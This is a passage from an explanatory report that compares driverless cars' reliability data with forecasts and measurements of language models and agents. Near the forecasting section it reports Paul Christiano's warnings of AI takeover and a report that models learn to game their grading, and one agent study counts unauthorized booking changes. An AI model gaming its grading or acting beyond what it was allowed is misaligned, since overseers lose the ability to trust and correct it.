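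It is unclear exactly which stops this count includes. The commission defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. If the count uses that definition, it leaves out every request that staff answered in under two minutes, and the total number of requests could be much higher. Waymo has also argued that someone would have to review each stop by hand to tell whether the car needed the help.

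The rate was the same in the second and third quarters, so it does not show the steady decline that Waymo described to Markey. However, two quarters are too few to show a trend, and the mix of driving changed as the fleet grew. Over the same two quarters, reported collisions per mile in California, including even the lightest contact, fell by about 40%. Evidently, the risk of a crash can fall without a matching fall in the need for help.

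The need for help can vary a lot. During the San Francisco power outage of December 2025, requests for help came in faster than the remote staff could handle them. Waymo (2026) told the commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had few problems until about 5 p.m., but over the 11 hours they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, or about 145 an hour. If the definitions match, that is about twice the average hourly rate for all of California in the third quarter of 2026, even though these stops were all in one part of San Francisco.

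More than 96% of the stopped cars eventually continued on their own, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion. During the outage, some cars needed a reply from remote assistance before they could move, although Waymo's letter to Markey describes this assistance as an extra safeguard that a car may use even when it can confidently proceed.

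So we should distinguish the help a car needs to avoid a crash from the help it needs to finish the trip. The staffing figures and reply times make it implausible that people prevent many crashes at the last moment. The stops suggest that, once every few hundred miles, a car meets a situation where its software either can't decide what to do or isn't allowed to decide alone.

### What detailed maps do

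Waymo makes detailed maps of a city before it enters. Maps of this kind usually record lanes, kerbs, crossings, signs and traffic lights to within centimetres. A car works out exactly where it is by matching its sensor readings to the map, and can then focus on whatever is temporary, such as other road users.

Suppose a car approaches an unusual junction with eight traffic lights. The map records which light controls the car's lane, so the software only has to find that light and read its colour. Without a map, it would have to work out from the camera images which light applies, and an odd layout could mislead it. The map therefore removes some of the distribution shift, because it gives the car the junction's layout even if the junction is unlike anything in the training data.

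A map describes the road only as it was at the last update. When contractors close a lane, the car has to detect that the map is wrong and work out the new layout from cones and signs. Waymo's cars failed in this kind of situation on freeways in 2026.

Several of Waymo's fixes give the cars missing information, such as which areas have no power, instead of training them to infer it. This is a kind of field-data loop, because events on the road lead to an update that helps every car. But a notice that one district has lost power doesn't help the software handle an outage in another, whereas a better model might handle both.

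Human drivers also do better on roads they know, so relying on a map is not in itself a sign of weak generalization. How much worse the cars would drive without one matters more, but Waymo publishes no crash rates for unmapped roads, so outsiders cannot separate the map's contribution from that of the trained models.

### How far the limits reflect what the software can do

Waymo's permitted area in California has grown in steps. In December 2022 it covered San Francisco and part of San Mateo County, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). Parts of Los Angeles followed in 2024 and San José in 2025. In August 2026 the commission approved a much larger expansion, which included Sacramento and San Diego. The number of census tracts in Waymo's reports then rose from 1,796 to 6,298, but Hubbard cautions that these tracts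 show the area Waymo reports on, not necessarily where its cars carried passengers.

In California, a geofence reflects an approval process as well as what the software can handle, though pessimists sometimes treat it as a measure of the software alone. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved the latest expansion in November 2025, almost nine months before the commission did. During that time Waymo could not sell driverless rides in the new areas, however well its cars could drive there.

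Limits can also tighten after a failure, as they did when Waymo withdrew from freeways. New rules let the California DMV restrict a company's fleet size, location, speed or weather conditions when public safety requires it, according to the agency's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

Waymo's crash rate stayed low as it added cities, which is some evidence of learning. But the company chose the order in which it added them, and it brought its maps and remote staff to each one. The record therefore shows that Waymo can expand to new places under these conditions, but not how far the trained software would get on its own.

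### Why disengagement reports compare poorly

California has required disengagement reports since 2014, and they seem to directly measure how often a car needs a human. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV (2026). Journalists and investors have often ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement.

The score depends heavily on how a company tests. A cautious company may tell its safety drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble, while another may let the software continue unless a crash is likely. If both used identical software, the cautious company would report more disengagements. A company can also improve its score by testing on easier roads.

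Disengagement rates are hard to interpret, as the figures for Nuro, a developer of self-driving technology, show. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog reports that Nuro had 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025, so the average distance between them fell from about 2,040 miles to about 650. Consumer Watchdog treats this as a bad sign for the robotaxi that Nuro is developing with Uber and Lucid. That may be right, but moving tests to harder streets or starting work on a new vehicle could also have caused the drop.

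The reports also leave out the most successful driving. The California DMV says that companies do not have to report disengagements for cars operating under deployment permits, and that it did not design the reports for comparing companies. Waymo reported 3.3 million test miles for 2025, but by Hubbard's figures it drove about 17 million miles in California in the third quarter alone. As a company's software matures, the reports cover a smaller share of its driving, mostly tests of newer software or tests in unfamiliar places.

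California has now dropped its old requirement for reporting takeovers. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* concludes that the old reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, partly because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Under the new rules, companies report a takeover during testing only if a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably. They also report hard braking and immobilized cars. These measures should be more informative, but they can't extend the old data series.

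### Tesla as the contrasting case

Tesla has taken almost the opposite approach to Waymo. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) works on most US roads, not just inside geofenced cities. It relies on cameras and does not need a detailed map of each street in advance. Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles with it, far more than Waymo has, but a human has to supervise throughout.

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public about five years before Tesla began even its supervised robotaxi service. If the amount of field data were the main constraint, we would expect Tesla, which has more of it, to have removed the human first.

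California's official disengagement reports exclude Level 2 systems such as Tesla's, so they can't show how quickly that system has improved. The best-known estimate uses figures from volunteers.

### METR's estimate of Tesla's progress

METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, usually reports a model's 50% time horizon. This is how long a human professional takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the measure from software tasks to other fields, including driving.

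The driving data came from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with records from two independent apps. METR took the average distance between disengagements for each software version and dropped versions with few miles. It gave city and highway driving equal weight and converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. It counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success on an hour-long task.

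The final step converts an average into a 50% horizon. If disengagements occur at a constant rate and average k apart, the chance of driving for a time t without one is e^(−t/k). This equals one half when t is k × ln 2, or about 0.69k. A car that averages 60 city miles, or two hours, between disengagements therefore has a 50% horizon of about 83 minutes.

METR found that Tesla's horizon had doubled about every 20 months, while horizons for software and reasoning tasks had doubled every 2 to 6 months. AI agents that operate a computer through its screen had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but they were improving at a similar rate, so driving was unusual for its slow growth. METR saw no clear sign in any field that progress was slower than exponential.

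At one doubling every 20 months, a tenfold gain takes about 66 months. That is slower than the 20 to 30 months per nine that Karpathy's recollection of his time at Tesla implies. With a doubling time of 2 to 6 months, the same gain takes 7 to 20 months.

The factor of ln 2 multiplies every version's result equally, so it changes the level but not the doubling time. The level would be wrong if failures cluster on a few difficult routes. A driverless car also needs to be far more than 50% reliable. If the failure rate is constant, as assumed above, a car with a 50% horizon of one hour has a 99.9% horizon of about five seconds.

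METR warns that drivers may use the system only where they expect it to work, which would make the horizon too long at any given time. This would distort the trend only if drivers' habits change, which they probably do. People who trust a new version may try it on harder roads, which would hide some of the improvement. Drivers also choose when to disengage the system, and many disengagements have nothing to do with safety.

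METR considers the lack of Waymo data a bigger problem. It thinks Waymo is probably far ahead, but Waymo does not publish the necessary figures. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, and METR was unsure how to interpret that claim.

The California data now allow a rough substitute. Waymo's rate of one remote-assistance stop every 206 miles, at METR's city speed of 30 miles per hour, gives a 50% horizon of nearly five hours. This is not directly comparable to Tesla's figure, which counts drivers taking over rather than cars stopping to request advice. The Waymo figure covers a limited, mapped area, but the cars had nobody inside to correct them.

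The comparison with software tasks has a similar weakness. A longer drive is mostly more of the same activity, so the driving horizon measures how rarely the system fails. But a longer programming task usually also requires more planning and harder decisions. A model could improve on such tasks by becoming more capable, without a comparable drop in its rate of careless errors. The gap between 20 months and 2 to 6 months suggests that reliability on the road improved slowly, but it does not show that driving is harder for AI than software is.

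### Where Tesla stood in late 2026

Tesla told Markey in March 2026 that it had run a "fully autonomous" service in Austin since June 2025, although the cars started with a human supervisor on board. It now runs robotaxis without supervisors, but not in California. Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* names Waymo as the only paid commercial robotaxi operator in the state.

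Removing the supervisors is progress, but the safety of the service is hard to assess. Tesla has to report crashes of its driverless cars to NHTSA, as Waymo does. To calculate a crash rate from those reports, outsiders also need to know how far the cars drove without a supervisor. Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles in December, but did not make clear how many were unsupervised. Even if all of them were, they would be too few to show an advantage in serious crashes, which would take about 18 million miles without a serious crash by the calculation used earlier for Austin.

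The launch is also hard to reconcile with METR's trend. At one doubling every 20 months, Tesla's horizon would have grown only about 1.8-fold between July 2025 and December 2026, which seems too little to explain why a system that needed a supervisor could now operate without one. Progress may have accelerated after METR's data ended, or many of the earlier disengagements may have been unnecessary. But Tesla also changed the task, since its customers use the supervised system almost anywhere, while its robotaxis work in selected areas and have remote staff who can move a stuck car.

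### Does Tesla refute the claim that data closes the gap?

Pessimists argue that Waymo's cars can drive without a human because they use more sensors, detailed maps and a limited domain, not because of data. Tesla has used data from its large fleet to improve its software for years, but its customers still have to supervise the car, while Waymo reached driverless operation with far fewer miles.

One reply is that Tesla's cars lack the right sensors. Waymo's cars use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, as well as cameras. If glare hides a pedestrian from every camera, more training on camera images cannot recover the missing information. On this view, Tesla's slow progress is weak evidence about systems that receive all the information they need.

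Another reply is that the computer inside the car limits the size of a driving model. The model has to react within a fraction of a second, and customers' older cars have weaker computers. In NVIDIA's offline experiments, a larger model needed much less data to reach the same accuracy. A language model in a data centre has no such limit on its size, so data might improve it faster than Tesla's pace suggests.

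Both replies are plausible, but both imply that field data was not enough by itself. Tesla could test both. If computing power is the bottleneck, cars with newer computers should need far fewer interventions on the same roads. If sensors are the bottleneck, the remaining failures should occur mostly in glare, darkness and bad weather. Without such figures, we can't tell which difference mattered by comparing two companies that differ in sensors, maps, computers and operating limits.

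Optimists can also point to the unsupervised service itself, which Tesla runs without Waymo's sensors. This undermines the claim that Tesla's approach can never work. It is weaker evidence that data was enough, because Tesla removed the supervisor only after adding its own operating limits and remote staff. A better test would be to remove the supervisor from customers' cars on any road they choose, but Tesla still sells those customers a system they have to supervise.

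## Forecasts and expert arguments: what people have inferred from driving

People drew conclusions about general AI from driverless cars long before there were enough rider-only miles to analyse. Some took slow progress on the road as a sign that general AI was far away. Others thought the method worked and would spread. Each argument combines a fact about cars with an assumption about how closely other AI systems resemble them, and the assumption is usually the weaker part.

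### Does driving have to come first?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in May 2019 that human-level AI could not arrive before driverless cars, because people can drive and an AI with human-level abilities would be able to as well. He relied on Chris Urmson, a former head of Google's driverless car project, for the date of driverless cars. Urmson expected them to join the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years." Brooks concluded that a group of experts was wildly optimistic because their average forecast for human-level AI was about 2099.

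A reader replied by citing interviews in which Urmson had also predicted tens of thousands of driverless vehicles within five years. On that reading, Urmson's estimate of 30 to 50 years was for replacing the cars already on the road, and the technology would work much sooner. Brooks answered that the early services would cover only limited areas, and that the 30 to 50 years referred to cars that could drive anywhere.

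Brooks was right about the limited areas, but his argument has a gap whatever Urmson meant. If any human-level AI could drive, the lack of a car that can drive anywhere shows that human-level AI does not exist yet, but not how long it will take to develop, because a breakthrough in general AI could solve driving at the same time. Urmson's estimate would set a minimum time to human-level AI only if it already allowed for such a breakthrough.

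The argument also leaves out AI that surpasses people at some kinds of work but can't drive. Systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes that same autumn.

By late 2025 some sceptics were arguing that if general AI were close, driving would already be solved. They pointed out that Waymo had only about 2,000 cars, despite 2018 deals for up to 82,000, and that Cruise, Uber and several others had given up. By November 2026 Waymo had 4,488 cars. This growth was no surprise, since the company had already planned to add about 2,000 cars that year. The sceptics were wrong to treat a small fleet as evidence that the technology had stalled. The fleet had taken five years to grow from about 600 cars to 2,000,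 then more than doubled in 15 months. Their claim that driving remains unsolved has held up better, since the cars still need remote staff and had to leave the freeways.

The same sceptics cited a failed forecast about programming. In early 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by the end of that year. That had not happened by the deadline, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

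### Average scores and rare failures

In *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), Vance asks why language and image models had progressed so quickly while driverless cars seemed stuck. Vance argues that researchers score models on average performance, whereas a driverless car has to match people's worst-case performance. On MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits, the best models get about 99.9% right. The test cannot measure much higher reliability, because it has only 10,000 images and a few are ambiguous. US drivers, by contrast, have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If they make 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal error in 10 billion decisions.

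These figures measure different things. Every misread digit counts as a failure, but most driving errors do no harm because the driver corrects them a moment later. One commenter on the essay suggested that neural networks are probably as good as people at classifying images at a glance, and that people avoid disaster by slowing down when they see something they don't understand. A driverless car can do that too. Assuming 100 decisions per mile, Waymo's cars have one injury crash in about 150 million decisions, compared with one in about 27 million for the human benchmark. These rates describe the whole system, which can look again, slow down or stop, so each separate judgement can be much less accurate.

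Vance's warning about averages still applies to language models. Vance had worked on AI for McDonald's drive-throughs, where the language model was not allowed to generate any text and people had to approve every spoken line in advance. This restricted what the system could say, roughly as a geofence restricts where a car can drive. By Vance's rough estimate, a model that wrote its own lines could cause no more than one offensive incident per 2.5 billion customers if it were to match the restaurant's staff.

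Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, argues in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023) that driving systems and language models both make statistical guesses based on their training data, without understanding their situation. She concludes that both will struggle when the world differs from that data. In March 2023, for example, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its model had estimated where the bus ended from the length of an ordinary bus, and had rejected correct lidar readings.

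The bus crash is a clear case of distribution shift, but we can't infer how often a system fails from how it works. Waymo's cars also rely on statistical guesses, yet they have 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Cummings wrote that driverless cars had roughly twice the human rate of rear-end collisions, but the later IIHS study found no such excess for Waymo. Her argument better supports her recommendation that regulators define operating boundaries for AI, since boundaries are most useful when nobody can predict how a system will fail.

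### Karpathy's case study and the cost of a mistake

Karpathy's *Self-driving as a case study for AGI* (2024) treats driving as a good early example of how society changes as automation increases. His claim is mainly about adoption, and it is hopeful because he assumes that automated driving has begun to work. In his October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy used the same example to argue for patience. He had taken a flawless demonstration ride with Waymo in about 2014 and thought the technology was nearly ready, but more than a decade later he still did not consider it finished.

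He expects a similar delay wherever mistakes can do serious harm, including in software, where a single security flaw can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. Patel noted that human drivers make a serious mistake about once every 400,000 miles, or seven years, but a coding agent works constantly and would get through the equivalent amount of work much sooner. At human speed, a thousand copies of an agent would do seven working years of programming in about 14 hours.

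Patel objected that developers spent much of that decade giving driverless cars basic perception and common sense, which language models now have from the start. Putting a model to work in a new field might then be like taking a current driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy doubted that language models start with that much, because they still have many gaps. He largely accepted Patel's other objections, that a car's model has to be small and fast, and that running another copy of a language model costs far less than building another car.

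Waymo's experience partly supports both men. The company now uses vision-language models, trained with Google's Gemini, to interpret scenes far outside the cars' usual training data. In August 2026 Waymo cited a police officer's hand signals at a collision as an example of what these models help with. But in the incident that led to that November's recall over hand signals, the car followed the officer's directions at first, so it may have interpreted the gesture correctly and still done the wrong thing afterwards.

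Karpathy suspected that Waymo used more remote staff than people realised, though he said he did not know the details. This premise of his argument now looks weaker, because Waymo's 2026 figures show about one remote worker on duty for every 43 cars.

Waymo is more optimistic and presents its ten lessons as truths that its safety data have validated. But the data only show that the whole system works, not which lessons mattered. Several of the lessons concern engineering around the learned models, so they are poor evidence that learning alone would be enough elsewhere.

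Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) uses driving to argue that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra describes two parts of this limit. Developers have to wait for a system to fail in real use before they can learn from the failure, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Waymo's long, staged expansion is consistent with both.

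The limit is weaker where a computer can check the answer. A proof checker or a set of software tests can find an error in seconds without involving the public, which may partly explain why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics and programming. A travel-booking agent, which Cotra mentions alongside cars, has to deal with real websites and real customers. Driving is therefore a better guide to such agents than to AI that proves theorems. For general AI, much depends on how far skills learned from checkable problems carry over to work that can only be tested in the real world.

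### Christiano's bets

In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped to invent the method of training language models on human ratings, bet at even odds that driverless ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He gave this a 60% chance and made about a dozen such bets, because everyone he talked to disagreed. Some of the bets also required the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes. His estimate fell below 50% by 2018, and he lost. In July 2023 Phoenix was the only city that might have clearly met the terms.

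Christiano later thought he should have said 30% to 40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours studying the field. He learned to give more weight to sceptics, and to expect a large gap between a pretty good system and one that is good enough to use.

But he did not conclude that reliability would hold back other AI to the same extent. He argued that driving is unusually dependent on staying alert and not making mistakes in rare moments, whereas programmers can test their code and think about it before anyone relies on it. Driving may also be harder to automate than engineering or science, because it relies on seeing and reacting quickly, which evolution has made people excellent at.

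Christiano also rejected the common view that experts had been wildly optimistic. Most of the experts he asked thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on driverless cars thought it was crazy. High company valuations are weak evidence of confidence. An investor could reasonably value a company at $30 billion, as Cruise once was, while seeing only a 10% chance that it would be worth $300 billion and a 90% chance that it would be worth nothing.

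After losing the bet, he gave even odds that ten of the 50 largest US cities would have a service by about the start of 2026. Waymo was in 14 cities by early September 2026. If nearly all of them count under his terms, his new forecast was off by less than a year, and the event he had bet on in 2016 took about ten years instead of seven.

### What a forecasting record can show

The table compares Christiano's forecasts with others that Brooks and his readers discussed in 2019.

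| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Christiano, 2016: 60% chance of a service in ten US cities by July 2023 | About three years late |
| Elon Musk, 2019: a million Teslas in 2020 that need nobody to pay attention | Tesla's robotaxi rides began in 2025, with supervisors |
| Urmson, 2019: tens of thousands of driverless vehicles within five years | Waymo had 4,488 in November 2026 |
| Brooks, 2019: no driverless Tesla taxis at the end of 2020 | Correct |
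| Christiano, 2023: even chance of ten large cities by about the start of 2026 | Close |

The sceptics did better on near-term dates, but this should change our view only modestly. Suppose an optimist gives an event a 60% chance, a sceptic gives it 20%, and it does not happen. The optimist had given that outcome a 40% chance and the sceptic 80%, so the result favours the sceptic by two to one. If we trusted both equally beforehand, we should now be about 67% confident in the sceptic. Twelve independent misses at these odds would favour the sceptic by about 4,000 to one, but Christiano's dozen bets add little because they all depended on nearly the same event.

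We also can't tell from a missed date what caused the delay. Rare failures held back driverless cars, but so did the pandemic, the cost of the vehicles, impatient investors and the permit process. Someone who expected delays because lidar was expensive would have made the same forecast, and earned the same credit, as someone who expected them because of rare situations on the road. Only the second reason is relevant to language models. To find out why a system fails, we need records of the failures themselves, such as recall filings and operating logs.

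### Slow, unreliable and dangerous

People who argue from driving often don't distinguish between the claims that general AI will arrive slowly, that it will be unreliable and that it will be dangerous. But robotaxis arrived slowly and have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers where they operate. Chatbots spread quickly despite frequent mistakes, because most of those mistakes had minor consequences.

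In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a 2025 reply to Karpathy, Mowshowitz accepts that driving shows how slowly a technology can spread, but denies that a slow start means a small effect. Waymo's weekly rides rose from 100,000 in August 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025. That was still only about 0.25% of US ride-hailing trips by his rough estimate, so most people had not noticed the growth. Growth has since slowed, from 2.5-fold in those eight months to about 1.6-fold in roughly the next ten, which brought weekly rides to just over 400,000 in early 2026.

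Mowshowitz's main point holds at any growth rate. He argues that even if general AI takes ten years and arrives gradually, society will still face the same risks, with some extra time to prepare. Vance worried that commercial pressure would produce AI that is almost always safe but still fails catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated.

Christiano's later forecasts show that the driving record may have little effect on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. In July 2023, after losing his bets, he gave a 30% chance that within ten years AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of human experts. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he used "takeover" to mean AI systems that pursue goals and that people could no longer stop. He called the risk "something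 like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano told Patel he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

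This was a large change. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he had long expected AI to take off relatively gradually and be made safe. His reasons included the recent mathematical results and the growing automation of AI research, which have little to do with cars. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano was too early about robotaxis and could be too early again, but one missed forecast is little reason to dismiss his warning.

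The warning also applies to AI that rarely makes errors. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's concern that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A model that learned to do this could pursue the wrong goal very reliably, and a falling crash rate would not be evidence against that.

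## Measurements of language models and agents: does the same gap appear?

People who argue from driverless cars to general AI assume that language models share the weakness of early driverless cars, which performed well on average but occasionally failed in ways that nobody would accept from a person. Several groups tested this in 2026 by repeating questions, rewording them, asking experts to judge the work, or checking answers in real use. Nearly all found the same weakness. However, part of it is not due to distribution shift, and agents can often check and redo their work in ways that a car cannot.

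### Easy questions, asked more than once

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers took their categories from elementary model mistakes that users had posted on social media, then wrote new questions. The questions come in 136 families of four. Each has an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

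The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, while one of the weaker models in the study scored 18.6%.

A stricter scoring rule lowers any score. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its errors at random will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Much of the drop is therefore what repeated use of a 97% accurate model would produce, and need not point to a separate weakness.

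Repeating the same question does not test distribution shift, because the input hasn't changed. In every family, each of the top five models got at least one of four attempts right, so they had the ability but did not use it consistently. Only the variants test how a model copes with changed conditions.

The questions are harder for models than typical easy questions because, in May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Newer models scored 96% or more in November, which suggests rapid improvement, although some questions may have been missed only by the weakest of the five.

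Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a harder visual test, eight models all failed 461 of 2,876 items in each of three runs. GPT-6 Astra, added later, scored better overall than the older Qwen-3.8-Max and came first in 11 of the 21 abilities measured, but it was worse than Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colour.

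### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Kapoor and Narayanan, who had used driving to argue that the outside world limits the pace of AI, also worked on *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark.

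Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and reworded the instructions in five equivalent ways. They also made the agents' tools fail at random and changed the format of the data the tools returned. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs on a task, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five. They deliberately gave agents that always fail a perfect score because they wanted to separate reliability from ability.

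Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on GAIA. The agents handled broken tools and changed data formats well. Many were more sensitive to wording, and might respond correctly to "cancel my subscription" but fail on "end my plan". This is mixed evidence about distribution shift, and the researchers caution that they tested only some of the changes an agent would meet in practice.

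The lack of progress is in the overall score, which leaves out accuracy and safety. Accuracy rose a lot, and safety also improved. The newest models broke far fewer rules, such as those against making unauthorized changes to a booking. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average would hide rare but severe harm. But a user cares about the total number of failures, and that fell. The study also predates the strongest models of late 2026.

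Average scores can be very stable even when single runs are not. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found a correlation of at least 0.98 between models' scores from one set of runs and their scores from another. Yet only 80% of individual tests had the same result in all three runs. A company could use such a benchmark to choose the best model and still not know whether the next job would succeed.

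### Reliability and the length of a task

METR's driving estimate used a 50% time horizon, but for software tasks it also publishes an 80% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent is expected to complete 80% of the time. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates.

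If failures occurred at a constant rate during a task, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Under that assumption, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the limit above which METR considers its estimates unreliable, would have an 80% horizon of about five hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

METR does not measure the 99% horizon, the length of task that an agent completes 99% of the time. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but this is an extrapolation. Progress in driving looked slow because people were waiting for failure rates far below 1%, and METR's measurements of agents stop well before that point.

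### Work that passes the tests but is not good enough

Programming benchmarks usually count a task as solved if the new code passes automated tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares those results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and METR points out that, unlike human programmers, they had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

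The coding company Cognition built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June. Maintainers write the grading criteria, which include following the project's conventions and not breaking existing features, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. A change that fails an essential criterion gets zero, and any other change gets a weighted score, so a score of 45% doesn't mean that a maintainer would accept 45% of the changes.

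Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, has larger tasks and higher standards than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. The table gives six models' scores on both versions.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
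| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

Harder tasks would lower the scores even without distribution shift, so the change in the gaps between models is more informative. All six models scored within eight points of each other on version 1.1, but their scores span almost 22 points on 2.0, and SWE-2 fell from third place to last. The similar scores on version 1.1 did not show how differently the models would do on more demanding tasks.

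Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, says that in its experience models still have trouble inferring what users want and respecting unstated constraints.

### A thousand steps at 99.9%

Small error rates matter in long tasks. Suppose an agent has to take 1,000 steps, gets each one right 99.9% of the time, and fails the whole task if any step is wrong. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, its chance of success is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To reach 99%, it would need to get each step right 99.999% of the time, which is one hundredth of the original error rate.

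Suppose the agent checks each step, and repeats it correctly whenever the check finds an error. If the check catches a fraction c of the errors, the chance of success becomes (1 − 0.001 × (1 − c))^1000. Alternatively, the agent could skip these checks, run a perfect test at the end, and start again if the result fails. With k independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.63^k.

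| Method | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| No checks | 37% |
| Step checks that catch half the errors | 61% |
| Step checks that catch 90% | 90% |
| Step checks that catch 99% | 99% |
| Perfect final test, up to 5 attempts | 90% |
| Perfect final test, up to 10 attempts | 99% |

A check that catches 99% of errors is as valuable here as making every step 100 times less likely to fail. This helps explain why AI can write long proofs and programs without being extremely reliable at each step. A proof checker is close to a perfect final test, and a failed attempt uses up only time and computing power.

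But real errors are not independent. Suppose an agent makes no errors on 90% of tasks but gets 1% of the steps wrong on the rest. It still gets 99.9% of steps right on average, but it now completes about 90% of the tasks instead of 37%. Clustered errors make the success rate on the first attempt higher than the simple calculation suggests, but they also make retrying much less useful, because the agent will fail at the difficult tasks again.

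METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts per task would solve 99.9% of the tasks. With GPT-5's results, no number of attempts would solve more than about two-thirds.

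Checking can fail for the same reason. In *TuringSpace* (2026), models had to solve visual puzzles by clicking and dragging on a screen. Misreading the image caused 57% of the failures. Models often misread the results of their actions too, so looking again didn't correct the mistake. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153.

An agent's stated confidence is also an unreliable check. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence was closer to their average success rate than older models' was. But on GAIA, it was not noticeably better at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones. A user could know that about one answer in ten is wrong, but not which one.

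A driverless car has less opportunity to check its decisions or try again. It can update its view of the road many times a second, which corrects brief errors, and it can slow down to gain time. But at 65 miles per hour, it would travel about 290 metres during a ten-second check. Remote staff can usually advise it only once it has stopped, and stopping on a freeway is dangerous. The car also can't undo a collision.

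### Errors in real use

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, researchers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics. In October, 13.9% of the answers were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter into, for example, missing a deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Claude was wrong roughly one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

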